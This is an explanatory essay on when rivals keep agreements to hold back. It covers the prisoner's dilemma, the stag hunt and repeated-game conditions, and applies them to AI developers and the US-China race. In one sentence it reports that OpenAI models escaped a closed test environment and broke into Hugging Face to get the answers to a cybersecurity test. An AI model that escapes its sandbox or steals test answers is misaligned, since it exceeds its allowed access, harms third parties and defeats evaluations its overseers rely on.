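# When Rivals Keep Agreements to Hold Back: The Conditions, the Evidence, and the Case of AI

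## What mutual restraint is and what it is thought to depend on

Mutual restraint is an arrangement in which rivals each forgo an action that would benefit any one of them that took it alone, on condition that the others forgo it too. Navies have used such arrangements to limit their battleships, and firms have used them to keep prices high. In 2026, people who build artificial intelligence began asking for one to slow their own industry. The restraint may be good or bad for everyone else, since a price-fixing cartel and an arms control treaty have the same structure. A party defects when it does what the agreement rules out, whether openly or in secret. If no court or government will punish defectors, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it only because breaking it would leave that party worse off once the others reacted.

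Unilateral restraint and deterrence of attack can look much like mutual restraint from outside. A company practises unilateral restraint when it delays a product it thinks unsafe, whatever its competitors do. It asks for nothing in return, and its rivals may overtake it. Under deterrence, a country leaves its neighbour alone because the neighbour would shoot back. The two countries have made no bargain, and both can go on enlarging their armies. Mutual restraint also involves threats, but the usual penalty for a party that breaks the agreement is that the others stop holding back too.

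Sometimes, too, nobody wanted the forbidden thing in the first place. The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this Harmony. His example is a government of pure free-traders, which would open its markets whatever other countries did. The opposite is Deadlock, where at least one side prefers open rivalry to joint restraint, so there is nothing to agree on. Agreements matter in the cases between these two, where each side prefers joint restraint to open rivalry but would rather defect alone than be the only one holding back. Oye repeats a colleague's advice, from Harrison Wagner, to suspect Deadlock first when one sees conflict and Harmony first when one sees cooperation. This is useful when reading the history of treaties, because states will keep a ban on something none of them wanted, and their compliance is then little evidence that the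 ban restrained them.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the standard model of the problem in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the story that goes with it, the police hold two suspects and can convict them only on a minor charge unless one talks. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one informs, that one goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence. Staying silent corresponds to a rival holding back as agreed.

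Game theorists give the four outcomes letters. T, the temptation payoff, is what a player gets by defecting while the other holds back; R is the reward for mutual restraint, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for holding back alone. With the customary numbers, where higher is better, the game looks like this (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | B holds back | B defects |
|---|---|---|
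| **A holds back** | R = 3, R = 3 | S = 0, T = 5 |
| **A defects** | T = 5, S = 0 | P = 1, P = 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by holding back. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by holding back. A does better by defecting in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. A promise beforehand does not help in a single play, because it does not change the payoffs. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985), the closing essay in the same symposium, adds the technical requirement that R be larger than the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that mutual restraint is better than an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited.

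Greed for the 5 and fear of the 0 both push A towards defection. The stag hunt, a game based on a parable of Rousseau's, removes the greed but not the fear. Hunters surrounding a stag will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which gives him a light meal and lets the stag escape. Each hunter therefore prefers joint restraint to defecting alone. Lowering T in the table from 5 to 2 produces this game. The best response to restraint is now restraint (3 against 2), while the best response to defection is still defection (1 against 0), so mutual restraint and mutual defection are both stable once each side expects them.

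In a stag hunt, whether A should hold back depends on how confident A is that B will do the same. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back earns A 3*p* on average, and defecting earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A should hold back whenever *p* is above one half. If being the only one to hold back is a disaster, say S = −2 instead of 0, the threshold rises to three quarters. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, no value of *p* is high enough, so reassurance can't produce cooperation as it can in a stag hunt. Oye cites Robert Jervis, another student of international politics, for the point that a hard prisoner's dilemma may turn into a stag hunt if the gains from cooperating rise relative to the gains from exploiting the other side.

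### Five conditions

Most rivals meet more than once and have some way to watch or punish each other. The conditions for lasting restraint come from these circumstances.

Mutual restraint depends first on whether the parties can see a defection, since they can't respond to one they haven't noticed. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can keep a truce on prices because each manager reads the other's sign every morning. A manager who gave private discounts to account customers could break the truce for months without the other noticing. The time between a defection and the moment the others learn of it is called the detection lag. It has to be shorter than the response window, which is the time in which the others can still respond before the defection becomes decisive. Methods of checking that another party complies are called verification.

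Restraint also depends on how many actors are capable of the forbidden act, whether or not they signed the agreement. Two flatmates can keep a kitchen clean if each washes up only as long as the other does. With twelve flatmates, nobody is sure who left a pan dirty, and a person who stops washing up in protest punishes eleven people for the fault of one. Oye makes the same point about a prisoner's dilemma with twenty prisoners instead of two, where retaliation falls on everybody and may spread defection instead of containing it.

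The gain from a unilateral move can vary from week to week under the same agreement. Two toyshops that agree to close on Sundays will manage it in February but struggle on the last Sunday before Christmas, when opening alone would bring in more sales. The extreme case is a breakout, in which one party advances secretly or suddenly to win a lasting lead before the others can respond.

Restraint is also easier between parties who will meet again. A tenant who moves out on Saturday has little reason to respect a truce about noise on Friday night. Future dealings matter more when a party gives more weight to the next period's payoff relative to this one's, a weight economists call the discount factor, δ. They also matter more when the game stays much the same from round to round, a requirement that Oye considers quite restrictive. Yearly military budgets meet it fairly well, but a surprise attack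 does not, because it changes what the victim can do afterwards.

Finally, there may be an enforcer, a body outside the rivalry that can penalise defection. Footballers, for example, don't have to trust the other team not to handle the ball, because there is a referee. In the table above, fining every defector 3 would cut T to 2 and P to −2, and holding back would then give a higher payoff whatever the other side did. But the enforcer has to detect defection reliably. If it catches only half of all defectors, the average fine is 1.5, T is still worth 3.5, and defecting against a rival who holds back again gives the higher payoff.

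### Where the list comes from

The list rearranges three dimensions that Oye named in 1985, when he and his colleagues asked why states sometimes cooperate with no authority above them: payoff structure, the "shadow of the future" (the prospect of dealing with each other again) and the number of players. For the second, he drew heavily on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had asked in *The Evolution of Cooperation* when egoists would cooperate without central authority. Oye calls detection "recognition" and says reciprocity needs it to work. He covers punishment under the number of players, as the difficulty of sanctioning one defector among many. Applying the theory to companies requires dropping his starting assumption that there is no enforcer.

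Oye's essay also describes a problem that the five conditions leave out, which he calls control. A government may notice a defection but be unable to respond because arms suppliers resist cancelling a weapon or a protected industry resists removing a tariff. Governments can also disagree about what counts as defection. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a statement of principles for détente, then held markedly different views of what would violate it. Reviewing the symposium's case studies, Axelrod and Keohane concluded that the three dimensions explain cooperation "to a considerable extent" but that perceptions are always significant and often decisive. The five conditions are therefore likely influences on cooperation, which can still fail when most of them are met.

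Parties can change these conditions by writing clearer rules, admitting inspectors, or splitting one large exchange into many small ones so that no single round is worth cheating on. Oye gives the example of selling a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars, which is safer for both sides as a series of deliveries and payments.

### The two rivalries in AI

In AI, the question arises both between frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, and between the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all operate under the United States government, which could in principle enforce an agreement among them, but no higher authority could enforce one between the two countries. The rivalries are linked because American companies and officials fear that slowing down at home would give China the lead, as Axios' *AI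 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

The companies and their employees began asking for coordinated slowing in 2026 chiefly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which speeds up later rounds. On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. The company argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that a pause by one company would do little except change who was in front. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He began to speak publicly of pacing,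 which means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier capabilities without necessarily stopping it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts explained the appeal to government by saying no company could credibly slow down by itself.

The employees' appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. An early copy carries 1,171 signatures, and the blogger Simon Willison soon afterwards reported 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the U.S. government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", not that anyone slow down yet.

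The signatories agreed on less than their number suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes personal comments from some of them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than panic. OpenAI's official reply, reproduced in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Others reject the premise. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), written in response to Anthropic's June proposal, cites the project's own research disputing that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that is right, there is much less to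 gain from joint restraint, and R in the table falls.

The companies' own statements only partly fit Axios's description of their position as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and this, taken at face value, is how a stag hunter ranks the outcomes. But in the same essay Anthropic describes the incentive to defect quietly as enormous, because whoever continues while the others pause could gain the lead. That makes T larger than R. The two passages are compatible if verification turns one game into the other by removing the chance of a secret lead. But a company that meant to cheat would also say it was willing to stop if everyone else did, so outsiders cannot tell from public statements which game the companies are in. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines,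 signed because the appeal "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. That is progress in a stag hunt, since it raises each side's confidence in the others, but in a prisoner's dilemma signatures change nothing until somebody can detect and punish a defector.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Given the four payoffs and the discount factor, we can use a formal model to work out exactly when holding back is the better choice. We can also use it to find errors in arguments that sound right. But we need other evidence to judge whether the payoffs match those a navy or an AI company actually faces. Oye was wary on this point, and repeated Thomas Schelling's remark that the solutions of formal game theory may do no more than steady the expectations of mathematicians.

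Laboratory experiments can establish causes because the experimenter changes one condition, such as whether the same two people will play again, keeps the others fixed, and counts how often the players cooperate. Oye already cited experiments in which repetition substantially increased cooperation. But the stakes are usually a few dollars, and the players are individuals who do not answer to shareholders or a general staff.

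In a large sample of real agreements, the parties have real stakes, and a researcher can test whether, for example, cartels with fewer members last longer. The result is only a correlation. Because rivals choose their partners and terms, a feature associated with longer-lasting agreements may simply indicate partners who would have cooperated anyway. Samples are also incomplete, most obviously because they omit secret cartels that were never caught.

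Case histories show how restraint holds or fails by recording who noticed a violation, what they believed it meant, and why they did or did not respond. But several conditions usually change at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Jervis studied the concert through which the European great powers jointly managed disputes from 1815 to 1854, and the attempts to do the same after each world war, which collapsed. His study can trace how each attempt went, but three cases are too few to show how much any one condition mattered. Oye described the full set of six studies in his symposium as only a limited test of the theory.

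## Repeated-game models: how each condition enters the calculation

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 by defecting, and the other player has no chance to retaliate. If the same two players will meet again, each must weigh that gain against how the other will respond in later rounds. Economists have developed this calculation furthest for companies, whose payoffs are in money, so many of the results below concern firms that keep their prices high. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derived many of these results in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission on how mergers affect collusion.

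### The basic condition

Suppose each player holds back until the other defects, and from then on defects in every round. Game theorists call this permanent retaliation, or the grim trigger. A player that complies gets R in every round. Next round's R is worth δR today, the one after that δ²R, and so on, and the whole series adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player that defects gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as defecting when

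R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the standard table, where T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, complying is worth 3/0.5 = 6 and defecting is worth 5 + 1 = 6, so the player is indifferent. A more patient player does better by complying.

A discount factor of 0.5 is very low for a business. Ivaldi and colleagues note that for a firm that can borrow and lend freely, δ is 1/(1 + the interest rate), so a δ of 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period. At 10% a year, δ is about 0.91 if a period is a year and above 0.99 if it is a month. But δ also depends on the chance that the player won't be there to receive future payoffs, so a minister who expects to lose office soon may have a much lower δ than the treasury's interest rate implies.

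Permanent retaliation is a convenient assumption because if it can't sustain cooperation at a given δ, no other form of conditional cooperation can, as Axelrod explains in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (2000). But it is a poor guide to behaviour. In Axelrod's computer tournaments between strategies for the repeated game, permanent retaliation came 7th out of 14 in the first and 52nd out of 62 in the second. Many opposing strategies defected occasionally to test whether they would be punished, and permanent retaliation never cooperated with them again. It had no way to announce its threat beforehand, so the threat couldn't deter those defections.

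Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving but requires more patient players. A player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, getting T in one round and S in the next. This yields more than steady cooperation unless δ is also at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds in the standard table.

### Detection

The basic condition assumes that the other side responds in the very next round. Suppose instead that a defector collects T for k rounds before anyone reacts. Everything it loses now starts k rounds away, and the condition becomes

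δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, δ must be about 0.79 when k is 3 and about 0.89 when k is 6. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), by the political scientist James Fearon, applies the same rule in continuous time to agreements between states. The detection lag and the discount rate appear only multiplied together, so halving the lag helps exactly as much as halving the discount rate. Fearon adds that if states could detect and answer a defection instantly, none would gain from cheating and there would be no enforcement problem.

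A delay in responding to a price cut makes an agreement as hard to sustain as an equal delay in detecting it. Ivaldi and colleagues get the same threshold for firms that notice a price cut at once but have fixed their own prices for k periods, as a mail-order company does when it prints its annual catalogue.

All this assumes that firms can eventually be certain when a rival has defected. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel that must police itself while demand changes unpredictably. In Jean Tirole's simplified version, which Ivaldi and colleagues work through, two firms each see only their own price and sales. In any period, demand falls to zero with probability μ. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether demand has disappeared or its rival has secretly undercut it.

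If the firms forgave every bad period, each would undercut the other and blame its rival's lost sales on the market. So a firm that sells nothing has to start a price war, even though in equilibrium neither firm ever cheats and both know it. The firms can keep these wars short. If customers vanish one period in ten and δ is 0.9, a one-period war is too mild to deter cheating, but a two-period war is enough. Two-period wars cost the firms about 15% of the profit they would have made if each could see the other's prices, and permanent retaliation would cost them nearly half. If customers vanish three periods in ten, the wars have to last four periods, and if they vanish in half of all periods or more, no amount of patience will sustain the cartel.

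Patience and monitoring can therefore substitute for each other up to a point. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) generalises this beyond cartels. It gives a single bound on how strong players' incentives can be, given how much they discount the future and how precisely they observe each other. The kind of information also matters. Some trade associations publish output figures for the whole industry, which may show members that somebody has cheated but not who. Figures for each firm make collusion easier because they would identify the cheat, but Ivaldi and colleagues point out that even detailed figures may help little if they arrive late.

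### The payoff from moving alone

Raising T from 5 to 20 raises the threshold to 17/19, or about 0.89, which is as much patience as a six-round lag required before. (A gain this large has to come at the victim's expense, with S at −20, for example. Otherwise the two players would do better by taking turns to defect. S does not appear in the condition for permanent retaliation, so the threshold stays the same.) A high temptation and a slow response together are more demanding than either alone:

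| Rounds before the others respond | Lowest δ if T = 5 | Lowest δ if T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Small differences in the right-hand column correspond to large differences in how long a defection must go unanswered to pay. For an actor that discounts at 10% a year, a defection worth 5 a round pays only if it goes unanswered for more than seven years, while one worth 20 pays after about fourteen months.

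Parties can also lower the threshold by making P worse. If open rivalry yields −5 instead of 1, the standard threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Firms sometimes do this by threatening a price war that drives profits below their normal competitive level, or by aiming the punishment at the offender. In one European case, against Compagnie Maritime Belge, shipping companies had allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted rival's vessels. Harsher punishment usually hurts the punishers too, so Ivaldi and colleagues require that carrying out the threat be in the firms' interest once a deviation has occurred. They admit that this can be hard to assess.

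### The number of parties

Suppose n identical firms share a fixed profit. Each gets 1/n of it per period as long as the price holds. A firm that shaves its price slightly takes the whole profit for one period and nothing afterwards. It complies if (1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5 to sustain the monopoly price, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. At δ = 0.6, two firms can hold the monopoly price, but if a third enters, the price falls to cost. Each extra firm increases the profit a cheating firm can take from the others and reduces the future profit it gives up.

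Unequal shares have a similar effect. A firm with a share s needs δ of at least 1 − s, so the agreement holds only if δ is high enough for the smallest member. A member with a tenth of the market needs 0.9, even if it has only one rival. Fearon finds the same between states, where the party with the worse terms is more likely to renege unless having no deal would hurt it badly.

The threat of entry also weakens the agreement, because incumbents have less to lose from a price war when a newcomer may destroy their profit anyway. If in each future period there is a probability μ that a newcomer enters and wipes out that period's profit, two incumbents can sustain the agreement only if δ ≥ 1/(2 − μ). At μ = 0.5 this threshold is 0.67, the same as for three firms with no threat of entry.

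None of these formulas rules out cooperation in a large group if its members are patient enough. The economist Scott Barrett thinks this is misleading for states, because the threat of permanent defection isn't credible. If one country broke a treaty and all the others then defected for ever, they would all be worse off than if they met and started again, which diplomats can always do. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), Barrett therefore requires a treaty to survive renegotiation. He considers a milder punishment, in which the cheat cooperates for one round while all the others defect, and then cooperation resumes. The others must prefer carrying out this punishment to forgiving the cheat straight away.

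In Barrett's model, cooperating costs a country c, and a country that cooperates gains d for each cooperating country, itself included. A country that defects gains b for each country that cooperates. During the punishment round only the repentant cheat cooperates, so each of the others gets b. If they forgave it at once, each of the N countries would get dN − c. The punishment is credible only if b ≥ dN − c, which means

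N ≤ (b + c)/d.

In Barrett's three numerical examples, the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation is two when b = d = 3 and c = 4, four when b = 2, d = 3 and c = 10, and 150 when b = d = 1 and c = 149. So no single limit on the number of parties applies in every case.

In Barrett's model, the less each country gains from full cooperation, the larger the treaty that countries can sustain. Take 150 countries with b = d = 1. If cooperating costs each of them 149, full cooperation leaves each country better off by just 1, and all 150 can sustain it. If the cost falls to 50, each would gain 100 from full cooperation, but the limit falls to 51 countries and the other 99 do better by staying out. The limit falls because countries are less willing to suspend cooperation to punish one member when cooperation is more valuable. Barrett measures the gain against what countries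 would do without a treaty, so a problem can be important even if the gain is small. When he assumed that every country keeps any treaty it signs, the limit for b = d stayed the same, because the difficulty is getting countries to join.

In Barrett's model, every country can see who cooperated. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study large groups whose members can't see this clearly. If there are no errors, a public alarm that sounds whenever anybody defects can keep a group of any size cooperating, since each member knows that its own defection would set the alarm off. But suppose each member defects by accident 2% of the time. Even if nobody means to defect, the alarm sounds in about 4% of rounds with two members and about 87% with a hundred. In the larger group, a deliberate defection therefore does little to change the chance of an alarm. Sugaya and Wolitzky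 prove that the information needed to sustain cooperation grows in proportion to the size of the group. They also show that punishing everybody together, as in a price war, fails in large groups at any reasonable level of patience.

Their example of a large cartel that works is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which has more than 7,000 members and government approval. It monitors each producer's sales, and a producer who breaks the rules may be searched or fined, have syrup impounded and eventually lose the farm. Producers don't seem to hold back out of fear of starting a price war.

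### Whether there will be a next round

If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, since nothing follows. Cooperating in the round before then can't secure later cooperation, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Fearon thinks this unravelling matters little in practice because it depends on both sides knowing the exact final date, and small changes to that assumption can restore cooperation. If the end is uncertain, with a 10% chance after each round that the relationship is over, a player multiplies its discount factor by 0.9.

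A longer wait between rounds also makes an agreement harder to sustain. The American government has used this against vaccine suppliers by buying in bulk. One large auction every few years gives a bidder more to gain from undercutting the others than many small auctions would, and the others must wait longer to retaliate.

A harder case arises when the defection itself may end the game. Suppose that after one round of defection, the defector has a probability q of having won for good, so that it goes on collecting T for ever and the others can no longer respond. Otherwise permanent retaliation follows as before. The condition becomes

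δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, restraint fails once q exceeds about 0.44. Even a player with almost perfect patience (δ practically equal to 1) defects once q exceeds 0.5. That player compares a certain 3 per round with a gamble that pays 5 per round forever with probability q and 1 per round forever otherwise, and at even odds the gamble is also worth 3. If the winner's prize is 10 per round instead of 5, the limit for a patient player drops to 0.22. More patience can't always rescue the agreement here, as it could in the earlier calculations, because a patient player also values a permanent victory more.

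The chance of a permanent win also shortens the detection lag at which a player will still comply. Suppose that each round of undetected defection carries a one-in-ten chance of such a win. A player with δ = 0.98 and the standard payoffs then complies only if the lag is five rounds or fewer, compared with up to 34 rounds without that chance. The response window in an AI pause matters for the same reason.

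Ivaldi and colleagues describe a commercial version of the problem. In innovative industries, a firm that expects a drastic innovation, its own or a rival's, sees less value in future collusion. If the innovation is its own, its rivals will also be less able to hurt it afterwards.

### Stakes that change over time

Steady growth in a market makes an agreement easier to sustain, even though a larger market also leaves more to gain by cheating. If profits grow at a rate g per period, the future becomes more valuable relative to today, and a firm behaves as if its discount factor were (1 + g)δ. With two firms and growth of 10% per period, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. If the market shrinks by 10% per period, the threshold rises to about 0.56. Competition authorities have often treated growth as a hindrance to collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues explain this by suggesting that growing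 markets attract new firms, which may weaken the agreement more than growth strengthens it.

A temporary peak in demand, by contrast, makes an agreement harder to keep, because the gain from cheating is unusually large while the punishment will come in ordinary times. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) built their model on this effect in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*. If demand in each period is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below average, two firms need δ of at least 0.6 to hold the full monopoly price during good periods. If good and bad periods alternate predictably, they need about 0.63, because the price war that follows cheating in a good period begins in a slump, when the cheating firm has less to lose.

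In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a cartel can survive a boom by lowering the agreed price just enough that undercutting it no longer pays, then returning to the monopoly price when demand falls. Parties to other agreements could likewise ask less of each other while the temptation to cheat is high. The earlier version of the article, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), contrasts this with the common belief among economists that price wars break out in recessions. The American cement industry was the standard example, but Rotemberg and Saloner were surprised to find that cement prices tended to fall in booms. They interpret price wars among railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s in the same way. These cases fit the model, though prices can fall in a boom for other reasons, such as new capacity.

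### An enforcer

An outside penalty works without any future rounds. If an enforcer catches a defector with probability p and fines it F, restraint is the better choice against a player who holds back when

pF ≥ T − R.

In the standard table, the expected fine must be at least 2, so an enforcer that catches one defector in ten must fine each one it catches at least 20. If T is 20, the fine at the same detection rate must be at least 170, which may be more than the defector owns.

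When the parties meet again, the enforcer only has to add the deterrence that their own retaliation doesn't provide. At δ = 0.4, the standard agreement narrowly fails because defecting is worth about 5.67 and complying 5, so an expected fine of 0.67 for the first breach is enough to save it. The fine must be larger when defection may win the game outright. At δ = 0.9, with a 60% chance of a permanent win worth 5 per round, the expected fine has to be 5.6, compared with 2 when the parties meet only once, and the enforcer must still be able to collect it from the winner.

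Barrett limits his theory to states because firms can have such an enforcer. If the law permits their agreement, firms can write it into a contract that a court will enforce. If the law forbids it, they can't openly negotiate terms or discuss how to respond to a cheat, as states can.

### What patience does not settle

A δ above the threshold makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Under the folk theorem, the central general result on repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because neither gains by being the only one to hold back. Barrett remarks that a single round can't explain why countries ever cooperate, and that the repeated game "can't explain why countries don't always cooperate".

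*Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) narrows the range of outcomes by requiring strategies to work without fine-tuning to the exact discount factor. It does not remove this difficulty, because a large set of outcomes still qualifies when players see each other's moves perfectly.

Some of these outcomes are lopsided. In the standard table, A could defect in every fourth round while B always held back. A would average 3.5 and B 2.25, and a patient B might accept this because the alternative is an average of 1. B would prefer the reverse. So the parties have to choose which agreement to enforce before they can enforce it, and Fearon's main result is that a long future makes that choice harder.

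Fearon models the negotiation as a war of attrition between two states. Each prefers a different deal, and both go without the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. A state that cares a great deal about the future has more to gain from holding out, because it puts more value on the later benefits of the better deal and minds the delay less. Patience therefore gives states a reason to put off making an agreement, even though it helps them keep one. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and both states discount the future at 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average delay is one year. Cutting the discount rate to 5% doubles the average delay.

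The result is less secure than the discount-factor condition because the model has other equilibria in which one side concedes sooner, and it allows only two deals. Fearon acknowledges that when the parties can propose any compromise, bargaining theory does not clearly predict whether they will delay. But he finds the pattern in trade negotiations. In the Kennedy Round, a set of tariff talks in the 1960s, the key concessions came only just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out in 1967. He also expects states to agree faster when the gains from cooperation will be short-lived, as when central banks act together to steady a currency, because they have less to gain by holding out.

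Fearon warns that the records of real negotiations can understate how often fear of cheating prevents agreements. States that expect cheating to ruin any possible agreement have no reason to bargain seriously, so they send no delegation or sign something vague. The negotiations that historians can study are therefore mostly those where the parties already thought enforcement was possible, and their records will contain many disputes over terms but little concern about cheating.

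## Models of arms control and AI races

In the repeated-game models, better detection always makes an agreement easier to keep. Between armed states it can also be dangerous, because an inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons learns things that would help attack it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a theory on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They started by asking why the world spent about 2.2% of its output, or $2.7 trillion, on its militaries in 2016, when states that arm against each other could in principle negotiate the outcome they expect and keep the money. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman think this can't be enough, because a state that isn't arming can prove it by letting the other side in to look.

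### When inspection is too dangerous

In one model, two states bargain repeatedly over how to divide disputed issues. One state can arm in secret, at a cost and with some chance of success, while the other monitors it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a division or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or a military build-up. Without an agreement, the arming state keeps inspectors out and tries to arm, since success would earn it a better division later. The monitoring state then either tolerates this or takes one of the costly steps.

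Under an agreement, the state that could arm gets a larger share of what is in dispute for as long as it doesn't arm. This reward can't exceed what the two sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, and the monitoring state can withdraw it only if it detects cheating. If spies and satellites are likely enough to catch cheating, the threat of losing the reward deters it without inspectors.

If they aren't, the arming state has to open its territory, and what inspectors see may improve the monitoring state's chances in a war. The monitoring state might then do better by using that knowledge than by honouring the agreement. In prisoner's dilemma terms, inspection makes it harder for the arming state to collect T but raises T for the monitoring state. When any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side exposes the other too much, no agreement is possible, although both would gain from one.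 Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

Their evidence comes from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. In their account, Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons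 that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

The last two findings are the most persuasive, because the theory predicts which weapons states will manage to limit. Failed negotiations are weaker evidence, since they usually have several possible causes. Earlier scholars blamed these failures mainly on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks could block agreements only because monitoring strict enough to satisfy them was too dangerous to accept. The record could support either view. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

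Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the theory to AI. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs a large building and a heavy power supply, so it is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. But the same cluster may run permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. Better analysis software would help the inspector detect violations but also extract more secrets from the same data. Daley expects a vicious circle in which countries restrict access for fear of spying, the restrictions leave doubt, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more access. Nobody has yet run a verification regime for AI, so this forecast is based on the history of nuclear verification.

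### Modelling the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the founding model of an AI race in 2016. Each team in the model chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so competition pushes all of them to take less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the model's results as an information hazard: catastrophe becomes more likely when teams know too much about their rivals' progress. For instance, a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to drop precautions it might otherwise have kept. Roussel and colleagues also infer from the model that more competitors would leave less room for a pause.

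Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) extended the question to states, comparing races in which governments know more or less about each other's capabilities. Roussel and colleagues cite both models to support the point that a pause is easier to sustain when winning is less decisive. The information hazard complicates verification, because an inspector who confirms that a rival has paused may also learn how close that rival is in the race.

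*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two identical countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects risk, and exactly one gets AGI first. The winner receives *A* and the loser *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

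Accelerating alone therefore brings a head start worth

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when g is greater than *c*. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so that g is 2. The payoffs then depend on how dangerous haste is:

| Shared cost of haste | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

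In both rows P is above S, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This follows from an assumption, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Once one country is racing, the other incurs *c* whatever it does, and joining the race can only improve its odds of winning. If two racers were much more dangerous than one, holding back while the rival races might be the better choice.

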